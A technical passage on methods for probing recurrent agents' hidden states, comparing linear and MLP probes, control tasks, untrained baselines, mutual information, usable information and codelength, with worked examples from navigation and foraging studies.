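| Linear, single cell | 1,282 | 95.7% | 66.1% |
| Convolutional, whole grid | 7.06 million | 96.5% | 88.6% |

A block counts as in view if it lies where the camera would be pointing, although the model receives no frames in this phase. FloWM renders its own prediction for that part of the room and writes it back to memory. This may keep the contents of those cells readable by a linear probe.

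For blocks out of view, about a quarter of the convolutional probe's correct answers needed neighbouring cells or a nonlinear combination of features. McMillen and Yilmaz infer that this probe computes part of the position. They caution that the two probes differ both in which cells they can read and in capacity, so the comparison can't separate the effects of these differences.

If a block's features had shifted into the next cell, for example, the single-cell probe would miss the block even though a linear map over a few cells could locate it. Testing both a linear map over each cell and its neighbours and an MLP restricted to a single cell would help to separate the explanations. Probes of the Sokoban agent that read one square at a time may also miss information held in neighbouring squares.

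The choice of probe also changes how FloWM compares with other memories. McMillen and Yilmaz built a tracker that stores each block's position and velocity as numbers and receives slightly noisy positions from the simulator. It found 90.8 per cent of the blocks that were out of view. FloWM scores about two percentage points lower with the convolutional probe and about 25 points lower with the single-cell probe.

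### Scrambled coordinates

*Understanding the limits of latent world models* includes a case in which linear and MLP probes perform differently only because of the coordinates used to represent the state. Its test environment is CartPole, where a controller moves a cart to swing a pole upright. The study passes the five numbers that describe the simulator state through three fixed 5 × 5 matrices. Between consecutive matrices, a leaky ReLU shrinks negative inputs to a fifth of their size. The combined function is invertible, so it loses no information.

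Linear probes recover the original five numbers poorly, while an MLP with two hidden layers of 64 units recovers them with an R² of 1. The planner uses the simulator's own equations rather than a learned world model, so this result demonstrates something about probes, not about what agents learn. A linear probe can score poorly even when the record of the state is complete, but the MLP has to unscramble that record first.

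The study also trained world models on scrambled inputs, including LeWM, which learns by predicting its own future internal vectors. LeWM's controller solved the task when one matrix scrambled the inputs and failed when two did. A single matrix is a linear map, so the controller failed as soon as the scrambling was nonlinear. The MLP probe's position error was about 0.5 per cent of the control error with one matrix and above 1.5 per cent with two, so it looked small even when the controller failed.

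The control error makes them look smaller than they might otherwise. The study fits the control probe to the true simulator state instead of a model's internal vectors, so the probe is much smaller. For CartPole, its first layer has 5 × 128 = 640 weights, compared with 196,608 for a probe on the 1,536-number vector of the world model DreamerV3.

The MLP probe for the image-based version of LeWM can also compute its target from several time steps, because the study gives it three consecutive vectors at once. Even if each vector contained only the cart's position, the probe could work out the cart's velocity by subtraction. A low velocity error from this probe would therefore not show that any single vector contains the velocity.

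### Another meaning of selectivity

In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) uses "selectivity gap" to mean the R² of an MLP probe minus the R² of a linear probe. Unlike Hewitt and Liang's selectivity, this measure involves no control task. High selectivity is reassuring, but a large selectivity gap means that the linear probe misses much of what the MLP finds. In the two-bit example without the stored product, the gap between the probes is 25 points, while their selectivities are −21.9 and 0.

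Zhang's study covers IRIS and DIAMOND, two world models for Atari games. For the horizontal position of the ball in Breakout, the best linear probe on IRIS had an R² of 0.85 and the best MLP probe had 0.91. Zhang takes this gap of 0.06 as a sign that the encoding is approximately linear. In one of DIAMOND's later layers, the linear probe's R² was −0.27 and the MLP's was 0.91, a gap of 1.18.

That gap is too large to be a fair measure of nonlinear encoding. A negative R² is worse than always guessing the mean, which a linear probe can do by setting all its weights to zero. The linear probe must therefore have overfitted. Zhang used the same penalty on large weights for every layer, but a heavy enough penalty for this one would have kept the gap to at most about 0.91. The layer may still encode the ball nonlinearly, but part of the reported difference comes from the linear probe's overfitting.

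### Plotting accuracy against probe size

Pimentel and colleagues argue that probes should be chosen for both accuracy and simplicity. If only simplicity mattered, the best representation of a word for their tagging task would be a one-hot vector, which has one entry for each word in the vocabulary and contains no information about context. If only accuracy mattered, probing would amount to building the best possible tagger. They propose plotting accuracy against complexity and keeping the probes that no other probe beats on both.

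For an agent, the same plot should include the control tasks. With the parity agent, for example, the experimenter can proceed as follows.

1. Take the hidden states and the episode split from the earlier recipe, and use windows of 12 bits as types for every probe, so that all probes face the same control task.

2. Train a linear probe, then MLPs with 2, 4, 10, 30, 100 and 1,000 hidden units. Search for the best weight decay separately for each size and task, and train each MLP from several random starts.

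3. At every size, measure held-out accuracy on the running parity, on the random labels, and on the equally difficult rule suggested earlier, the parity of every other bit.

4. Plot the three accuracies against the number of hidden units, with the linear probe at the left edge. Add lines for the majority-class rate and for the ceiling of the random labels, and show the spread across random starts.

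Suppose the linear probe scores 96 per cent on the running parity and 53 per cent on the random labels, while the largest MLP scores 98 and 94 per cent. The capacity of the large MLPs then hardly matters, because the linear probe already decodes the parity.

If the linear probe is instead at chance, and accuracy on both parities rises together once the MLP has about ten hidden units, the state probably stores recent bits and the MLP computes both parities from them. If only accuracy on the running parity rises at that size, it is more plausible that the state stores the running parity nonlinearly, and an intervention on the state can test whether the agent uses it.

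The experimenter can compare linear probes and MLPs on one scale by using training accuracy on shuffled labels, the complexity measure described earlier, instead of the number of hidden units. Pimentel and colleagues also summarize the plot with one number, the hypervolume, which is roughly the area under the curve of the best probes, but they advise against reporting it without the curve. The area can be similar whether a probe decodes the parity with no hidden units or needs 30, although these results support different conclusions about the agent.

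## Comparison networks: untrained, observation-only and differently trained

A control task changes the labels but keeps the hidden states. The experimenter can also keep the real labels and train the probe on vectors from another source, such as an untrained copy of the agent, the observations themselves, or an agent trained with a different loss. If the probe does as well on these vectors, its accuracy on the original agent is weak evidence about what that agent learned.

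### What random recurrent weights retain

An untrained recurrent network is a demanding baseline because even random weights mix each input into the hidden state, where a trace of it survives for some time. Take a linear network with N units, fixed random weights A and c, and one number u_t as its input at each step:

h_t = A h_{t−1} + c u_t

Substituting the formula into itself, step by step into the past, gives

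h_t = c u_t + A c u_{t−1} + A² c u_{t−2} + …

The state is therefore a weighted sum of past inputs. If every eigenvalue of A is below 1 in absolute value, the contribution of old inputs fades. Each delay has its own direction (c, Ac, A²c and so on), so a linear read-out can separate recent inputs from one another. Jäger's *The echo state approach to analyzing and training recurrent neural networks* describes large recurrent networks in which training adjusts only the read-out, and reports that recall of inputs from 100 steps earlier is "easily obtained".

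Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Ortega (2024), in *Memory of Recurrent Networks*, credit Jäger (whose name they spell Jaeger) with the usual measure of this trace, linear memory capacity. For each delay k, the experimenter fits the best linear read-out for u_{t−k} and squares the correlation between the recalled and the true input. The capacity is the sum over all delays:

MC = Σ_{k≥0} corr²(w_k · h_t, u_{t−k})

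where w_k contains the read-out weights for delay k.

If the inputs are independent, the capacity cannot exceed the number of units, N. The state can be rewritten as N uncorrelated components, each with variance 1. The squared correlation for one delay is the sum of that input's squared correlations with the N components. For any one component, the squared correlations with all past inputs add up to at most 1, because each is the share of the component's variance that the input explains. The total over all components is therefore at most N. Ballarin and colleagues note that linear networks with random weights almost surely reach this maximum.

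Published measurements often disagree with the theoretical value. Ballarin and colleagues attribute the disagreement to numerical error, because the directions for long delays become too similar for a computer to separate reliably. A probe has the same problem, along with limited data and a penalty on large weights, so it will usually recover fewer than 128 inputs from 128 random units.

An agent's starting weights may also make the trace of earlier inputs fade quickly. If a GRU's gates start near one half, the network keeps roughly half of its old state at each step, and about a thousandth after ten steps. Such a network is a weak baseline for anything that happened long ago, which may be one reason the untrained model in Memory Maze barely beat a constant guess. A stricter comparison adds a second random network with weights chosen to make its memory fade slowly.

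### Sums are easy and long parities are hard

A single untrained unit shows which variables such a trace makes easy to decode. Suppose h_t = 0.9 h_{t−1} + u_t, with independent inputs u_t. The unit explains 19 per cent of the variance of the latest input and only 2 per cent of the variance of the input ten steps earlier, but 81 per cent of the variance of the sum of the last ten inputs.

An agent's position is a weighted sum of its past actions if it moves in fixed compass directions. If the network also receives each move as an input, a linear probe may decode position well over short episodes from the hidden states of a network with random weights. If the agent instead turns and walks forward, the effect of each step depends on its heading, so position is no longer a weighted sum of the actions.

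Parity is much harder to decode. In a linear network, every read-out is a weighted sum of the bits, and the parity of two or more fair bits is uncorrelated with any such sum. A nonlinear network also contains products of bits, but the argument for the capacity bound limits these too. Sixteen fair coin flips have 65,535 parities, one for each non-empty subset of bits, and all of them are uncorrelated with one another. With 128 units, their squared correlations with the best linear read-outs add up to at most 128, an average of about 0.002 per parity. Random weights don't systematically favour the parity of all 16 bits, so if a linear probe decodes it accurately, the probe is almost certainly using something produced by training. An MLP probe might itself compute a shorter parity from the trace, so the trained and untrained networks should be tested with the same kind of probe.

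### Equal accuracy, different selectivity

Hewitt and Liang used an untrained network alongside their control tasks. They ran a bidirectional LSTM (BiLSTM) with random weights on ELMo's trained word embeddings, so only the recurrent part was untrained. The table gives results for a linear probe on parts of speech and a bilinear probe on grammatical parents. Accuracy on random tags is accuracy on the real task minus selectivity.

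| Network | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity, tags | Parents | Selectivity, parents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained BiLSTM | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 | 79.9 | −4.3 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 89.7 | 6.7 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 | 84.5 | 6.2 |

On real tags, ELMo's second layer beats the untrained network by only 0.3 points. With an MLP probe, the untrained network scores slightly higher, at 97.1 per cent against 97.0. From these accuracies alone, one might conclude that the second layer had learned nothing about parts of speech.

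Selectivity alone also cannot show whether the probe relies on what the network learned in training. The second layer's selectivity of 31.4 shows that the probe cannot memorise word types freely, but the untrained network also has a selectivity of 20.6, even though its recurrent layers were never trained. Combining the two controls is more informative. Accuracy on random tags is 10.5 points lower on the second layer than on the untrained network, so the probe has less information about word identity, yet its accuracy on real tags is no worse. Something else in the second layer must make up for the loss, and Hewitt and Liang conclude that the probe relies on properties that emerged in training.

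For grammatical parents, accuracy alone already separates the networks, probably because a word's identity determines its parent much less than its part of speech.

Reducing the probe's training data can also reveal a difference between trained and untrained networks. Hewitt and Liang describe a 2018 study by Zhang and Bowman in which probes on trained and untrained BiLSTMs had almost the same tagging accuracy until they were given fewer training examples. The probes on trained networks then did significantly better, which fits the earlier finding that tagging probes trained on fewer sentences are more selective.

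The same combination is useful for agents. A trained maze agent might discard the colours of walls it has passed, whereas a random network keeps a trace of everything. If position probes are equally accurate on both networks, but control accuracy on recent input windows is much lower for the trained agent, then the networks differ in a way that can't be seen from position accuracy alone.

### Probing the observations instead of the state

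A probe on the current observation shows how much of the label is available without memory. The memoryless agent in the 2016 maze study and the observation-only probes in the Sokoban study both served this purpose. Comparing such a probe with one on h_t is fair only if their inputs are similarly processed. A linear probe on raw pixels may fail to decode position even if every view is unique, so a linear probe on h_t could beat it because the agent's image encoder has already extracted useful features. The baseline should therefore use the encoder's output, together with the last action if the recurrent layer receives it.

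A window baseline gives the probe the last m observations and actions instead of the agent's hidden state, to test whether a short record of inputs is enough. For the parity agent, as shown earlier, a window of eight fair bits doesn't help the probe predict parity after step eight. If a probe on the hidden state scores 90 per cent at step 12, the state must carry information from before the window.

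That information could still be a longer record of the bits, so the experimenter should also extend the window to the whole history. At step 12, the best possible linear probe on all 12 bits is right only 61 per cent of the time. A linear probe that scores 90 per cent on the hidden state therefore shows that the network has combined the bits.

A window baseline does not replace an untrained network, because random units can combine bits by accident, as the tanh unit in the previous section does.

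### Maps in the memory of blind agents

Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, trained agents to walk to a given point in virtual copies of real houses. The agents had no camera and found walls by bumping into them. At each step they received the goal's location, their own position and heading relative to the start, and their last action. They were rewarded for progress towards the goal and for reaching it, and no loss term trained them to build a map. In new houses, they reached the goal in 95.1 per cent of episodes.

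The agent's memory consisted of the output vectors and cell states of three LSTM layers, 3,072 numbers in all. After each episode, a decoder with fully connected and convolutional layers used this memory to predict which places within 2.5 metres of the agent's path were free to walk on. The comparison memory came from an LSTM with random weights that processed the trained agent's trajectory, so both memories summarised the same history. An untrained agent acting for itself would have taken different paths.

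The measure was intersection over union, the area free in both the predicted and the true map divided by the area free in at least one. It averaged 32.5 per cent for the trained memory and 12.5 per cent for the untrained one, in houses new to both the agent and the decoder.

The team also gave each memory to a second agent, which learned to make the same journey again. They measured success weighted by path length (SPL), which is 100 per cent if an agent always succeeds by the shortest route. The second agent scored 85.0 per cent with the trained memory, 13 points more than with either an empty memory or the untrained one. The first agent scored only 62.9 per cent, but the 22-point gap overstates the value of the memory, partly because the second agent attempted only journeys that the first had completed. The first agent's average rises to about 66 per cent when its failures are left out.

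These comparisons show that random recurrent weights are not enough, but they do not establish that the agent stores a map. An untrained LSTM probably retains little from hundreds of steps ago, so decoding from the trained memory might work better only because that memory keeps a longer record of the path. The decoder could then mark the area around the path as free and fill in the rest using what it had learned about typical houses. For example, when an agent walks along one wall, the decoder often predicts a parallel wall, as in a corridor. Wijmans and colleagues acknowledge that such predictions also depend on knowledge of how buildings are laid out.

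A decoder trained on the list of visited positions would show how much of the map follows from the path alone. This extends the window baseline to the whole episode. Decoders recovered the agent's past positions less accurately on detours than elsewhere, which is some evidence against an exact record of the path. However, a selective record would produce the same result.

For past positions, the team also trained decoders on memories from a different trajectory, which shows how well a decoder can do from the agents' general habits. For positions 100 steps in the past, the average error was 1.0 metre with the right memory and 3.2 metres with the wrong one. But the right memory also contains the current observation, which includes the agent's position relative to the start. At step 100 of an episode, the agent was at the start 100 steps earlier, so the current observation is enough to determine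 that past position. A decoder trained on the current observation would therefore be a stricter baseline than one trained on the wrong memory.

The collision result needs a window baseline too. A linear probe on the memory detected with 98 per cent accuracy whether the last action had caused a collision, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. Two successive positions and the last action may be enough to detect a collision. If a free step covers 0.25 metres in any direction and a blocked one covers almost nothing, the displacements of free steps form a circle around those of blocked steps. A linear probe on the two positions could not separate them, but a small MLP could. The linear probe's success on the memory therefore suggests that the LSTM had done part of this nonlinear computation, and probing an untrained LSTM could show whether that required training.

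To find out how much history the agents needed, the team rebuilt the agents' memory from only the last k observations. Success was close to zero with k = 1, and performance kept improving until k reached about 1,000. This tests behaviour, but a map decoder trained on these shortened memories could also show how far back the map's information goes.

The result did not clearly extend to agents with a depth camera. For these agents, the untrained memory had the higher intersection over union (42.9 per cent against 40.1), but the trained memory had the higher balanced accuracy (61.8 per cent against 53.1). Balanced accuracy averages the accuracies on free and blocked places, so a decoder that marks every place as free scores 50 per cent. Its intersection over union equals the share of free space. If that share was about 43 per cent, the decoder on the untrained memory may have done little more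 than mark every place as free. Reporting both measures for a constant guess would have made the conflict easier to interpret.

### A foraging agent with and without a position loss

Training losses other than reward can also shape the hidden state. The foraging agents of Simmons-Edler and colleagues had to find food and water and avoid predators in a 96 × 96 grid world. They saw only the 9 × 11 cells around them, and earned reward for keeping health, food, water and energy above half. For the side task mentioned earlier, a small output head on the GRU predicted the agent's position relative to its starting point. The squared error of this prediction was added to the training loss with a weight of 0.025.

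Such a head is in effect a probe whose errors change the agent during training, unlike the classifier in the 2016 maze study. So it is unsurprising that a separate linear decoder could recover position from the hidden states, and that its accuracy fell to chance when the agent was trained without the position loss.

This result limits what the decoding can show about reward. The paper's abstract attributes the agents' planning-like behaviour "purely" to emergent dynamics, and in a 2026 account of the work, Simmons-Edler and colleagues stress that the model had no training objective for planning. However, the model was trained to estimate the present position, though not future ones, and future positions are easier to predict once the present one is available.

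A decoder could beat the study's average-displacement baseline using only the agent's present position. The baseline is roughly the error of assuming that the agent stays where it is. Suppose positions vary around the starting point, and the correlation between the present position and the position some steps later is 0.5. The best linear prediction then places the agent at half its present distance from the start, because the agent tends to come back. The root mean squared error of this prediction is 13 per cent lower than that of assuming no movement. The foraging agents did return to their starting point periodically. Testing a decoder given only the true present position would show how much of the apparent foresight comes from this tendency.

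Agents trained on reward alone may still have had a sense of place, even though position decoding fell to chance. The decoders were linear and predicted coordinates relative to the start, but an agent could store the way to a food patch nonlinearly or in another form. Simmons-Edler and colleagues attribute the lower performance of agents trained without the position loss to an inability to encode position, but performance fell only in large arenas, and the agents' movement patterns hardly changed. Either those patterns don't require coordinates relative to the start, or the agents stored these coordinates in a form that the decoder missed. In both cases, accurate position decoding doesn't explain the behaviour well, since much the same behaviour occurred without it.

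The study also compared the same agents early and late in training, and found that position decoding improved. An early checkpoint has the same architecture and the same initial weights, so the improvement must come from training. However, the position loss and the reward were both active throughout, so either or both could have caused it. The agents also stayed near the starting point for long periods early in training, and began to travel much further only after about 20,000 training iterations. The early and late decoders therefore had to predict different ranges of positions from different histories. Running both networks on the same recorded trajectories, as Wijmans and colleagues did with their untrained LSTM, would remove that difference.

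To measure what reward contributes, the experimenter could train another GRU on the foraging agent's recorded observations, using the position loss alone. If position were just as easy to decode from this network, reward would have contributed to the decoding only by determining where the agent went.

A decoder recovered rough maps from the blind agents' memory, even though those agents learned from reward alone. But they received their exact position at every step and only had to remember where they had been. The foraging agents had to infer their position from changes in what they saw. The paper's description of their GRU lists only the observation and the previous hidden state as inputs, not the last action. Reward alone may teach an agent to retain positions it receives without teaching it to compute them in a form that a linear probe can read.

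## Information-theoretic probing of recurrent states

A probe may recover a variable much better from an agent that has computed it than from one that has stored only the inputs needed to compute it. The two agents' hidden states can still contain the same amount of information about the variable, which information theory measures without reference to any probe.

The entropy H(z) is the average number of bits needed to report the value of z. For the parity of fair coin flips it is 1 bit. The conditional entropy H(z | h) is the average number of bits still needed by someone who knows the hidden state and makes perfect use of it. The difference is the mutual information:

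I(z; h) = H(z) − H(z | h)

### A hidden state adds nothing to the history

The agent computes h_t from the history with fixed weights. Anyone who has the history and the weights could run the network and obtain h_t, so h_t cannot improve on the best prediction from the history. This is the data-processing inequality:

I(z_t; h_t) ≤ I(z_t; history up to t)

If every history leads to a different hidden state, the two sides are equal, because the history can in principle be recovered from h_t.

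Pimentel and colleagues apply this argument to BERT, a language model. They assume that BERT never produces the same vector for two different sentences or positions, which is plausible because the vectors consist of real numbers. Under this assumption, BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence itself, whatever BERT has learned.

The consequence for the parity agent is easy to calculate. Suppose fair coins supply t bits and the target is their parity.

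| The hidden state stores | Mutual information with parity |
|---|---|
| The parity | 1 bit |
| All t bits | 1 bit |
| All t bits in an invertible code that looks random | 1 bit |
| All bits except one | 0 bits |

In the last row, the missing bit is equally likely to make the total even or odd, so the other bits give no information about the parity. Mutual information can therefore show that the state has lost information needed to compute the parity, but it cannot distinguish a state that stores the parity from one that stores the bits themselves. In exact arithmetic, even an untrained GRU's state would normally have the full bit of mutual information with the parity.

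Pimentel and colleagues ignore the limited precision of computer arithmetic, which matters more for a recurrent agent. If a network halves its old state at each step, a bit from 30 steps ago contributes about a billionth of its original size. A 32-bit floating-point number close to 1 has a resolution of about one ten-millionth, so rounding can erase that bit. When a real agent loses information this way, the inequality is strict.

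### The case for the best-performing probe

The mutual information is unknown, but a probe gives a lower bound on it. Let the probe's loss be the average of −log₂ of the probability that it assigns to the correct label. Then

loss = H(z | h) + KL

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average number of extra bits that result from the probe's probabilities differing from the true ones. It is never negative, so H(z) minus the loss is at most the mutual information.

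Suppose a probe for parity always assigns a probability of 0.9 to its answer and is right 90 per cent of the time. Its average loss is 0.47 bits, which gives a lower bound of 0.53 bits. A second probe that assigns 0.99 and is right 99 per cent of the time has a loss of 0.08 bits, which gives a lower bound of 0.92 bits. The second bound is the better estimate, regardless of the probe's size, because the higher of two lower bounds is closer to the true value.

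Pimentel and colleagues conclude that experimenters should always use the best-performing probe. On this view, Hewitt and Liang's distinction between a representation that encodes a property and a probe that has learned the task is a false dichotomy, because a probe that learns the task comes closer to extracting all the information the representation contains.

In place of control tasks, which change the labels, they propose control functions, which change the representation. A control function c removes part of the information in h, and the gain is what the full representation adds:

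gain = I(z; h) − I(z; c(h)) = H(z | c(h)) − H(z | h)

Their control functions replace each BERT vector with a vector that depends only on the word. One uses fastText, whose trained word vectors are the same in every sentence. The English part-of-speech labels have an entropy of 3.61 bits. The probe's loss was 0.39 bits with fastText and 0.23 bits with BERT, a gain of 0.16 bits.

In theory the gain can't be negative, since c(h) is computed from h. Yet the estimated gain over fastText was positive in only five of the eleven languages, and in Turkish it was −0.13 bits. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the negative values to limited training data, which left the probes on BERT further from their optimum. The estimates therefore depend on how easily a probe can extract the information, which the theory was meant to exclude. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge this and call for a formal definition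 of ease of extraction.

For an agent, the natural control function maps h_t to the current observation, but this function exists only if h_t still determines the observation. A state that stores only the running parity, for example, doesn't determine the latest bit. The experimenter can instead use o_t itself as the baseline, but then the difference in information can be negative even with perfect probes.

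### How control functions relate to control tasks

Zhu and Rudzicz compare the two methods in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*. They rewrite a probe's loss as H(z) − I(z; h) + KL. A low loss then requires an informative representation, a small KL term or both, which they take as support for Hewitt and Liang's distinction. But the KL term can't be negative, so the loss can't fall below H(z) − I(z; h), a limit the probe can't change. The formula is therefore equally compatible with Pimentel and colleagues' position.

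They also show that the two methods estimate mutual information with almost the same error if selectivity is computed from losses instead of accuracies. The proof assumes that the control labels are independent of the representation, which is true of shuffled labels. It therefore doesn't cover Hewitt and Liang's structured control task, because there the word determines the label and can usually be identified from the vector.

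The empirical agreement is also weaker than the paper suggests. Over more than 10,000 probe configurations, the rank correlation between selectivity and gain was 0.16 in English, 0.14 in Spanish and 0.09 in French, so the two criteria often rank probes differently. Zhu and Rudzicz call the agreement high because the accuracy and loss versions of a single criterion correlate just as weakly, between 0.06 and 0.18.

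### Usable information

In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020), Xu and colleagues proposed a measure of information that accounts for how hard the information is to extract. In one of their examples, an encrypted message about an opponent's plans has high mutual information with the plans but is of no use to a reader who can't break the code.

Their measure, usable information or V-information, depends on a family V of probes, such as all linear probes. The V-entropy of z given h is the lowest average loss that any probe in the family can reach:

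H_V(z | h) = inf_{f ∈ V} E[−log₂ f[h](z)]

H_V(z) is the same quantity when the probe receives a blank input, and usable information is the reduction in loss:

I_V(h → z) = H_V(z) − H_V(z | h)

V-information equals ordinary mutual information if V, the family of functions available to the probe, contains every possible function. With a smaller family, computation can increase usable information. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that this does not violate the data-processing inequality, because the computation makes existing information easier to use without creating any. For example, a network that computes the parity of two or more stored bits lets a linear probe read that parity, which the probe could not compute from the bits themselves.

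Ridge regression scores belong to the same framework, because under suitable restrictions usable information reduces to R².

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, extend the measure to ask what a representation adds to a baseline. With the current observation as the baseline, the conditional usable information is

I_V(h_t → z_t | o_t) = H_V(z_t | o_t) − H_V(z_t | o_t, h_t)

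The experimenter trains one probe on o_t with zeros in place of the hidden state and another on o_t and h_t together, then subtracts the second probe's loss from the first's.

The table gives both measures for the parity of eight fair bits, where o_t is the latest bit. The last row uses the hidden state from one step earlier, which is assumed to store the parity of the first seven bits.

| Hidden state | Usable, linear | Usable, MLP | Conditional, linear | Conditional, MLP |
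|---|---|---|---|---|
| h_t stores the parity | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| h_t stores the eight bits | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| h_{t−1} stores the earlier parity | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The second row distinguishes storing the bits from storing their parity, which mutual information can't do. The linear value is exactly zero because the best logistic regression has zero weights, as in the two-bit example, and assigns each answer a probability of one half. A line could still classify three of the four combinations in that example correctly, but this doesn't increase usable information because the confident mistakes on the fourth add at least as much log loss as the correct answers remove.

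In the last row, neither the earlier parity nor the latest bit alone gives any information about the new parity, but together they determine it. A probe on the state would therefore score the same as a probe on the observation. Conditional probing detects the full bit of information, provided that the probe can combine the two inputs nonlinearly.

Conditioning on the current image also avoids penalising an agent for leaving out of its hidden state what it can already see. Suppose a maze has 64 squares, or 6 bits of position, and the image narrows the position down to four squares that look alike. The hidden state stores only which of the four it is. A probe on the image recovers 4 bits and a probe on the state recovers 2, so subtracting the image's score from the state's gives −2. The conditional value is 2 bits, because the state supplies the 2 bits missing from the image.

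Hewitt and colleagues used conditional probing to revisit which of ELMo's two layers better represents parts of speech, a question Hewitt and Liang had left open. They used linear probes, with ELMo's word embeddings as the baseline. For detailed English tags, subtracting the baseline's score gave 0.20 bits for the first layer and 0.16 for the second, while conditioning on the baseline gave 0.21 and 0.20. Most of the second layer's apparent disadvantage was therefore in information that the word embeddings already provided.

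Choosing V still means deciding what counts as accessible. Hewitt and colleagues recommend choosing the family for reasons outside the theory, as a hypothesis about how the network stores the variable. The form of the agent's policy head, discussed earlier, is one such reason. Real probes also perform worse than the best member of their family, so with little data the estimate can be too low or even negative.

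Usable information is an average over examples, but it can also be calculated for a single example. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes this pointwise version, which is negative when the model would do better without its input. For example, if a probe gives the true parity a probability of 0.05 and the blank-input probe gives it 0.5, the value for that time step is log₂(0.05/0.5) = −3.3 bits. Averaging these values across episodes at each time step shows when the variable becomes readable and when it stops being readable.

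### Codelength

Usable information doesn't measure how many examples a probe needs to learn. Voita and Titov (2020) account for this in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. They imagine a sender who has the representations and the labels, and a receiver who has only the representations. The codelength is the number of bits the sender needs to transmit all the labels.

In the online version, both parties agree beforehand on the type of probe, its random seed and the training procedure. The sender transmits the first block of labels with a uniform code, which takes log₂ K bits per label for K possible labels. Both parties then train identical probes on that block, so the sender never has to transmit the probe's weights. The sender uses the probe's probabilities to encode the second block, and the number of bits this takes equals the probe's loss on that block. They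 retrain on everything sent so far and continue until the receiver has all the labels.

Suppose there are 1,000 labels with five equally common values. Without a probe they cost 1,000 × log₂ 5 = 2,322 bits.

| Labels sent | Labels used for training | Bits per label | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 | None | 2.32 | 232 |
| Next 100 | 100 | 1.5 | 150 |
| Next 200 | 200 | 0.8 | 160 |
| Last 600 | 400 | 0.3 | 180 |
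| Total | | | 722 |

If another agent's hidden states give 2.2, 1.7 and 0.6 bits per label in the last three blocks, the total is 1,152 bits. Probes trained on all 1,000 labels might be equally accurate on both agents, but the variable takes more examples to learn from the second agent's states.

Voita and Titov also describe a variational code, in which the sender transmits the probe itself. The code length is the number of bits needed for the weights plus the probe's loss on the labels. Weights that need little precision take few bits, and training removes units whose weights take more bits than they save on the labels.

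They tested both codes on ELMo with Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech control task, using an MLP with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. The table shows the online codelengths in thousands of bits.

| ELMo layer | Real accuracy | Control accuracy | Real codelength | Control codelength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| First | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| Second | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

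On the word embeddings, the probe was more accurate on random labels than on real ones, so selectivity was negative. But the random labels took 1.7 times as many bits to encode, because the probe needed many more examples to learn them. (The codes for random labels were at least twice as long only on the other two layers, although Voita and Titov describe them that way in general.) The variational code was also longer for random labels than for real ones.

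Codelength also separated trained networks from untrained ones more clearly than accuracy did. On a larger tagging dataset, accuracy on the first layer was 97.8 per cent for ELMo and 95.7 per cent for a copy with random weights above the embeddings. The online codelength was 192,000 bits for ELMo and 294,000 bits for the random copy.

For the parity agent, codelength can show that a probe is memorising. Suppose the probe is given one label from each of 1,000 episodes, the parity after eight fair bits. If the state stores only the eight bits, a probe that memorises patterns needs 1 bit to encode the label each time it sees one of the 256 patterns for the first time. It sees about 251 of them, so the codelength is about 251 bits even if the probe retrains after every label. If the state stores the parity, the probe needs bits only until it finds the direction that encodes it. But an MLP probe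 may learn the parity rule before it has seen every pattern, so its short code doesn't prove that the agent computed the parity.

### Codelength for episodes

The blocks must consist of whole episodes, for the same reason as the training and test sets. If the 1,000 labels in the example came from 100 episodes of ten steps, the blocks would contain 10, 10, 20 and 60 episodes. Splitting an episode between blocks would still be valid compression, since the receiver also has the earlier labels, but the code would then be short partly because the label changes slowly.

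Keeping episodes whole doesn't solve the problem of repeated labels. If each episode has one fixed goal out of five, the uniform code uses 2,322 bits for the 1,000 labels, although the 100 goals contain only 232 bits of information. Most of the apparent compression could come from this repetition. Using one label per episode is safer, as is comparing codelengths only between networks that have processed the same episodes.

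Codelength combines the difficulty of learning and the remaining errors into one number. Pareto probing, described earlier, keeps them separate by plotting accuracy against probe complexity. The plot is more useful for finding the size at which a probe starts to succeed, and codelength is more useful for determining which of two hidden states makes a variable easier to learn.

### Recurrent Q-learning agents and the belief

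Lambrechts and colleagues trained agents by recurrent Q-learning and repeatedly estimated the mutual information between the hidden state and the belief during training. Such an agent learns to predict the discounted future reward of each action from the history, and usually takes the action with the highest prediction. They compared five types of recurrent cell, including LSTMs, GRUs and two cells designed for long-lasting memory, and averaged the results over four training runs.

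In the T-Maze, the first observation tells the agent whether the treasure is up or down at the end of a corridor. After that, the agent sees only "corridor" until it reaches the junction. In a stochastic version, it moves in a random direction with probability 0.3. In the Mountain Hike, the agent walks towards a summit and observes only a noisy measurement of its altitude. In a harder version, the agent also has a random orientation that it can't see.

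Both the agents' returns and the estimated information rose during training. The correlations below combine all five cell types.

| Environment | Linear correlation with return | Rank correlation with return |
|---|---|---|
| T-Maze, length 50 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| T-Maze, length 100 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Stochastic T-Maze, length 50 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Mountain Hike | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Mountain Hike, random orientation | 0.60 | 0.62 |

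In the deterministic T-Maze of length 50, the belief always identifies one of 102 states (51 positions for each of the two treasure locations). Its entropy is therefore at most log₂ 102 = 6.67 bits. The best agents reached an estimate of about 6.5 bits, and no agent with an estimate below 5 bits achieved the maximum return.

The task requires only 1 bit of memory, for the treasure's side, although the threshold is 5 bits. An agent that remembered only the side could act perfectly, because it can see when it has reached the junction. Position accounts for another log₂ 51 = 5.67 bits, so an agent that knew its position but had forgotten the side would exceed the threshold and still choose correctly only half the time. The total weights each variable by its entropy, not by its importance for the next action.

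These agents probably track position because of how they learn. The treasure's discounted value depends on the number of steps to reach it, so an agent that predicts this value needs to know how far away the treasure is. More generally, Lambrechts and colleagues point out that Q-learning requires a richer summary of the history than the optimal policy does.

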